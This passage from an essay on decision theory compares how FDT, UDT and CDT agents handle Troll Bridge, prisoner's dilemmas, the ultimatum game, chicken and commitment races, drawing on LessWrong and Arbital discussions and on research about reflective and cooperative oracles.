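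Another commenter showed that a troll can also defeat agents that don't use conditioning. If the troll counts crossing as dumb whenever PA proves that crossing is harmful, nearly the same proof shows that an agent loses the bridge if it crosses, whatever method it uses to imagine what would happen. This includes agents that intervene. Demski replied that this definition of "dumb" is unfair to agents whose methods don't have to agree with such proofs, and that a troll should punish only reasoning that a theory's supporters would regard as bad.

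That reply preserves Troll Bridge as an objection to conditioning, but it also makes the causal version's success depend on which troll it meets. Demski doesn't endorse the example as an argument for CDT. He has defended EDT against similar criticisms, though he says those defences don't work here. He also allows that the problem may be too hard for any theory. Kollin is also unsure what to conclude from it.

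One commenter suggested that an observer who sees the agent start to cross the bridge should expect an explosion, but that the agent shouldn't use this inference when deciding. This seems right for the bridge. But an agent that followed this as a general rule would ignore whatever its choice reveals about its own reasoning, and that is its only evidence about whether a near-twin will cooperate.

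## Players with conflicting aims

An agent playing against a near-twin can learn something about its opponent from its own choice, because the two resemble each other. Often, though, a player knows little about its opponent except that the opponent wants something else. FDT and UDT give much less guidance in such games, and their recommendations depend heavily on the agent's prior beliefs.

### Dai's contest

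In the comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai imagined a contest run by Omega in which two people each design an AI. The AIs first face single-player problems, such as Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. They then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against each other without seeing each other's source code. Each designer receives utility equal to their AI's total score.

Dai did not think it irrational for people to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If the designers would defect, they should also build AIs that defect, even if this means adding an exception to an updateless algorithm. Suppose the payoffs are those of the twin prisoner's dilemma, and both designers submit the same UDT program. The AIs cooperate and receive $1,000,000 each. But a designer who expects the other to submit that program can gain another $1,000 by submitting one that defects in this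 game and otherwise follows UDT. The other AI can't see the exception, so it can't respond to it.

Dai wanted a rule that needed no exceptions and arrived at "do what my creator would want me to do". On input X, the agent imagines that its creator had enough time and computing power to write a table of the best output for every input, and returns the entry for X. This agent pays Omega in counterfactual mugging, because its creator would have wanted that when writing the code, and it defects in the contest. One reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory. The creator's table is a policy, so the rule resembles UDT1.1, but the table depends on what the creator believes about the other AI. Two creators who expected their designs to match would want their AIs to cooperate.

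A UDT agent cooperates only if M connects its output to the opponent's, and an agent following FDT as published cooperates only if its graph does. Without that connection, either agent defects for the extra $1,000, as a CDT agent would. Knowing that the opponent is rational doesn't establish the connection.

The outcome also depends on whose decision the opponent copies. Commenters on LessWrong discussed a program called BOT, which always does what UDT would do against BOT. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. A UDT agent cooperates with BOT because its own output determines BOT's, and so it gets 2 instead of 1. BOT therefore cooperates with everyone, so a CDT agent can defect against it and get 3.

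One commenter concluded that CDT beats UDT in this game. Another replied that BOT contains a copy of the UDT player, and that a similar program built from CDT would defect against a CDT player. They agreed about the payoffs, but the first compared different agents' results against the same opponent, while the second compared each agent's results against an opponent built from that agent.

The problem changes if the players can read each other's code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) constructs programs that cooperate with each other without being identical and never cooperate with an opponent that defects. For example, a program could cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two such programs would both cooperate if they had a proof that both do, so by Löb's theorem, which also appears in the Troll Bridge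 argument, they can find that proof. The AIs in Dai's contest have no code to reason about in this way.

### Slepnev's boundary

Slepnev thinks that such games lie outside decision theory. His account of UDT as a Nash equilibrium doesn't cover even the perfectly symmetric prisoner's dilemma. He found this "a bit worrying" but was willing to leave the dilemma to a theory of bargaining. He expected that nobody would ever reduce game theory to decision theory, and compared the attempt to going back from Einstein to Newton.

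The commenter who had debated the button games with him was more hopeful, partly because of work on reflective oracles. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) start from the fact that classical game theory treats players as special by listing them in the description of every game. They wanted an agent that could reason about other players as ordinary parts of the environment, which is difficult because those players may be reasoning about the agent too.

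A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will output, even if those programs consult the oracle. It can randomise its answer when giving either definite answer would make that answer false. If all the players use such an oracle to predict each other and then maximise expected utility, they play a Nash equilibrium without needing a special rule for games.

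But the only equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. *Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 series of posts presenting joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, tries to do better by choosing among the different reflective oracles that are possible. Suppose that each player's program cooperates with exactly the probability that the other cooperates. Any shared probability p is then consistent. With the payoffs used for BOT, each player expects

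2p² + 3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + p.

A cooperative oracle selects p = 1, which is best for both. More generally, it selects a Pareto optimal outcome, meaning one where no player could do better without another doing worse. The definition covers only players whose programs refer to each other. If it covered all programs, every program would have a counterpart with the opposite utility function, so every outcome would be Pareto optimal.

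The oracle chooses only between outcomes that the players' programs already allow. If both programs always defect, it cannot make them cooperate. The outcome in the example depends mostly on the players' decision to match each other, and neither FDT nor UDT tells an agent to adopt that rule against a stranger. According to the posts, the problem of defining what is fair to each player is also "still wide open".

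Slepnev was once excited about reflective oracles, but lost interest when he realised that an oracle would need a "will of its own" to get the players past mutual defection. He had also predicted that research on programs that read each other's code would produce a "zoo of solutions" instead of one best answer, and later thought it had. The commenter thought such a zoo was quite likely for game theory in general, but suggested a more modest use for cooperative oracles. Players who simply maximise expected utility could use one to reach an equilibrium that is close to the best available for all of them. This would extend how UDT1.1 selects an equilibrium to players with different utility functions, though they would still defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

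Some of the mathematics has been worked out. *Distributed Cooperation* formalises a procedure that finds a Pareto-optimal equilibrium in games with any number of players and moves. However, *Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* notes that results on cooperative oracles use a different mathematical setting from the usual ones on reflective oracles. In 2025, Cole Wyeth and colleagues put the theory of reflective oracles on firmer foundations.

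Slepnev's boundary seems right for Dai's contest, where the rules omit the one fact that would decide the matter. It is less convincing for games in which one player is known to predict the other. FDT and UDT apply to those games and can disagree about them.

### Dividing ten dollars

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split $10 with a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if not, both get nothing. Under CDT and EDT, a responder offered $1 should take it, since the alternative is $0. A proposer who expects this will offer $1.

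Published FDT and UDT1.1 disagree about the following version, constructed here as an illustration. The proposer can offer any whole number of dollars from $1 to $9. She predicts perfectly how the responder would react to each offer, then makes the lowest offer the responder would accept.

Suppose the responder's policy is to accept only $5. Here is what happens if it changes its response to a single offer:

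| Change to "accept only $5" | Proposer's offer | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 | $5 |
| Also accept $3 | $3 | $3 |
| Also accept $8 | $5 | $5 |
| Refuse $5 | No acceptable offer | $0 |

No single change to this policy helps the responder, and the same is true of "accept only k dollars" for every k from 1 to 9. The responder gets less if it also accepts a lower offer, the same if it also accepts a higher one, and nothing if it refuses k. A published FDT agent that chooses one response at a time, and correctly expects its other responses to follow one of these policies, will therefore keep to that policy and may end up with any amount from $1 to $9.

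A UDT1.1 agent compares all 512 combinations of responses. With each combination, the agent gets the lowest offer it would accept, so the best is "accept only $9". The proposer foresees this, offers $9 and keeps $1.

Published FDT can also lead to other results if the agent has different expectations. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to accept or refuse each of the other offers. Its response to $6 matters only if it would refuse everything lower. In that case, accepting yields $6, while refusing yields an average of about $6.63 from the higher offers it might accept, so it refuses. For $7, accepting yields $7 and refusing yields an average of $6.25, so it accepts. It refuses everything below $7 and ends up with $7.

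As in the table game with the red and blue rooms, the theories disagree because one response affects the value of another. Both agents are updateless and know exactly how the proposer depends on them.

### Proposers who don't predict

The policy "accept only $9" is good only if the proposer responds to it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* imagined a "5%-Bot" that always offers 5%. Even an updateless responder should accept this offer, because refusing wouldn't have led to a better one.

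In the $10 game, suppose there is a probability c that the proposer is a simple machine that always offers $1, and that otherwise it is the predictor. A responder that accepts $1 is sure to get $1, because the predictor will then offer $1 too. A responder that accepts only $9 gets 9(1 − c) dollars on average. A UDT1.1 agent therefore refuses $1 whenever c is below 8/9. For example, if it thinks there is an 80% chance that the proposer is the machine, it still refuses $1, because accepting only $9 gets it $1.80 on average.

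If c is 1, the theories agree. The agent's responses no longer affect each other, so it accepts $1 whether it chooses them one at a time or chooses a policy.

The proposer may also commit in advance. She would like to be known for offering only $1, while the responder would like to be known for rejecting anything less than $9. If each commits without first learning the other's commitment, they both get nothing. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* calls this "precommitment warfare" and says that neither player has an obvious way to commit "logically first". Its author knew of no formal solution derived from a plausible theory.

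*Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* proposes an even split. A player who commits to an extreme demand should expect the opponent to have done much the same, while two players who commit to offering and accepting half will both do well. This argument again assumes that the players are related, and even related players may not have a reason to prefer an even split. Suppose they are exact copies, and before the game each had an even chance of getting either role. If they agree on a split that gives one role x dollars and the other 10 − x, each copy's average payoff is $5, whatever x is. UDT1.1 will select an agreement, but it can select an equal one only through its tie-breaking rule.

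A commenter similarly objected that if a single algorithm controls both players, it will choose whatever split maximises its utility function, which could be 80/20. Letting the players reason separately about each other doesn't remove the need to decide how much each one's payoff counts.

### Making unfairness unprofitable

A responder who insists on exactly half gets nothing from a proposer who thinks $4.99 is fair. But a responder who accepts every slightly unfair offer gives proposers a reason to make them. Yudkowsky has proposed a way to avoid both problems.

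Yudkowsky introduced it with a different game in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Two agents that know each other's source code play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They get 12 each if both always cooperate and 8 each if both always defect. One agent will cooperate only if it may defect once without retaliation, which would give it 14 and the other 9. Yudkowsky thinks the other should refuse, even though 9 is better than 8, because otherwise anyone who could read its code would offer it only this bargain.

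Now suppose the agents honestly disagree about what is fair. The first thinks each should get 12, and the second thinks the first should get 11 and the second 13. They could settle for 10 for the first and 11 for the second. The second agent then gets less than the 12 it would have received under the first agent's idea of fairness, so it gains nothing by having a different idea. The first agent also gets less than the 11 that the second thinks it deserves. Yudkowsky's general rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the fair one.

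In the ultimatum game, the responder can follow this rule by refusing some unfair offers at random. If $5 is fair and the proposer tries to keep $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than $5. Arbital suggests accepting an offer of q dollars, for q below 5, with probability

(5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

The exponent makes the proposer's expected payoff fall gently as her offers get worse. The table compares this rule with one set of acceptance rates that Arbital reports from experiments on people:

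| Offer | Accepted under the rule | Proposer expects | Accepted by people | Proposer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

People punish low offers much more than the rule requires. Arbital suggests this could make sense if some other responders accept low offers, since a proposer might make a low offer in the hope of meeting one of them. People are also much more willing to accept $2 when they know the experimenter didn't allow the proposer to offer more.

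Under this rule, players with different ideas of fairness sometimes destroy money they could have shared. Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each player what the other considers that player's fair share. In the four-round game this would be 11 and 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. But a player's payoff would then not depend on how much it allows the other to have. One commenter imagined "pirates" who choose the worst outcome for the other player whenever their own payoffs are equal. Even a very small penalty for unfairness would deter them.

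Neither FDT nor UDT leads to Yudkowsky's rule without further assumptions. A UDT1.1 responder that is certain it faces the predicting proposer still demands $9, which is better than the $5 it would get under the rule. If instead a fraction f of proposers offer $5 whatever the responder would do, and the rest are predictors, demanding $9 is worth $9(1 − f) on average, so the responder should settle for $5 only if f is above 4/9. The rule also needs a fair point to start from, for which Yudkowsky's 2013 post assumes a "magical" definition of fairness. A later post in the *Cooperative Oracles* series formalises the proposal by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited, but each player must still supply its own set.

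### Chicken and the prior

In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. Each would most like to dare while the other swerves, but if both dare, they crash. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) analyses a version in which one driver, a perfect predictor, moves first, and the other, Alice, sees that move before choosing. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, slightly less if both swerve, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash.

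If Alice updates on seeing the predictor dare, she swerves, because −1 is better than −10. The predictor foresees this and dares. An updateless Alice would dare in response to a dare, so the predictor swerves and she gets 0. Unlike in the ultimatum game, she doesn't need to choose a whole policy to get this result, because daring in response to a dare is better for her however she would respond to a swerve. Published FDT and UDT1.1 therefore agree here.

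Now suppose that with probability c the predictor is "crazy" and dares regardless of what Alice would do. Alice then loses 10c on average if her policy is to dare, and 1 if her policy is to swerve when the predictor dares. She should swerve only if c is above 1/10.

This is the probability she assigns before seeing anything. If c is 1/20, she adopts a policy of daring. If she then sees the predictor dare, she can infer that the predictor is crazy, since a normal one would have swerved. She still dares and crashes, much as an updateless agent takes the Left box in the Bomb problem.

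The same numbers apply to a threat where the victim loses 1 by giving in and 10 if punished. Refusing deters people who make threats only when they expect them to work, but not people who would threaten and punish regardless. An updateless victim refuses if its prior makes the second group rare enough. Dai once suggested that an agent could profitably bind itself to start a war unless a CDT agent handed over 99% of its resources, and that the same threat might be less profitable against a UDT agent. Dai wasn't sure of the second part, because UDT isn't fully specified.

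Macé and colleagues are mainly interested in priors that leave something out. Suppose Alice had never considered that the predictor might be crazy until she saw it dare. They suggest that she ask what prior she should have started with, given what she can now imagine, and follow the best policy under that prior. If she now thinks c should have been above 1/10, she swerves.

But a normal predictor can foresee this too. It can dare so that Alice thinks of a crazy predictor and swerves. Alice could prevent this by ignoring every new idea that an opponent could exploit, but then she would crash into a predictor that really was crazy, even if she had come to think such predictors were common. Macé and colleagues prefer that Alice reconsider, although this leaves her open to exploitation.

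### Commitment races

Alice's opponent, the predictor, moves first in time, but Alice has the advantage because the predictor's move depends on her policy. It is much less clear who has the advantage when the drivers predict each other. If each driver's program simulates the other's before choosing, neither simulation finishes. One program has to stop simulating and commit, and the other can then learn of the commitment and respond to it.

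Daniel Kokotajlo describes the resulting incentive in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences, regardless of how a situation arose. Such agents make threats they expect to work and give in to commitments others have already made. If two of them play Chicken, the driver who throws out the steering wheel first wins. "First" refers to the order in which the agents learn about each other as they think, which may differ from the order on a clock.

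Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it learns what the other has done. If both do so, they may crash. Kokotajlo gives the example of two AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allots, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for dividing gains. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into war.

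Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to "making a bunch of commitments all at once". The sooner an agent does it, the less its decisions will depend on what others have committed to, but the less it will know about them. Demski similarly describes two UDT agents in the same room as racing to make "the most uninformed decision".

Yudkowsky later argued on LessWrong that such races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. If someone refuses to accept less than $6 of the $10, Yudkowsky would offer $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6, and committing earlier wouldn't help them. He was particularly suspicious of reasoning by which the agent with less computing power wins.

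Dai was less confident that a good solution exists, even in theory. Dai had thought about the problem since 2009 without much progress, and did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory, even one described as informally as UDT1.1. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic problem he couldn't resolve, and said he was only describing properties that a solution should have.

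Another participant pointed out that refusing to give in works only against opponents who respond to incentives. An opponent might have committed to an extreme demand because the commitment looked good under its own prior. It would then punish refusal even though doing so no longer benefited it. This opponent is making the same kind of choice as the updateless Alice who crashes, so a defender of updatelessness cannot easily dismiss it as foolish.

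### Recent replies

The argument continued under Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). Soto had described updateless agents as afraid to learn things that might weaken their bargaining position. Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn anything and then react as its past self would have wanted.

Soto accepted this but said that the agent must still decide in advance which of its actions should depend on what it learns. If its choice in chicken depends on what the other driver does, it can avoid a crash, but the other driver can take advantage of it. If its choice doesn't depend on this, it may win or crash. No rule settles the matter for every prior, so agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash. Greater intelligence may not help, because the opponents would be more intelligent too. Soto compared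 the task to beating a copy of oneself at Go.

A commenter proposed that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe, which would leave them no reason to avoid thinking. Soto replied that others might still commit early to exploit such agents, and that the proposal would be safe only if nearly everyone followed the same convention. The commenter was willing to accept some such losses because the alternative seemed much worse.

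In April 2025, the post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent AI could easily avoid commitment races by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still hoped the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

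*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, also tries to limit the damage. In its example, two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Neither can immediately verify what the other has done, so both demands may be fixed before either finds out. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, however they would have bargained without it.

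In chicken, for instance, the drivers might agree to replace a crash worth −10 with a penalty of −2. This helps both of them if they dare and swerve as often as before. But if Alice used the new penalty in her calculation, her expected loss from daring would be 2c instead of 10c, and she would dare whenever c was below 1/2. The agreement therefore needs some way to stop the drivers from daring more often in response to the smaller penalty. It also does not specify which driver should swerve.
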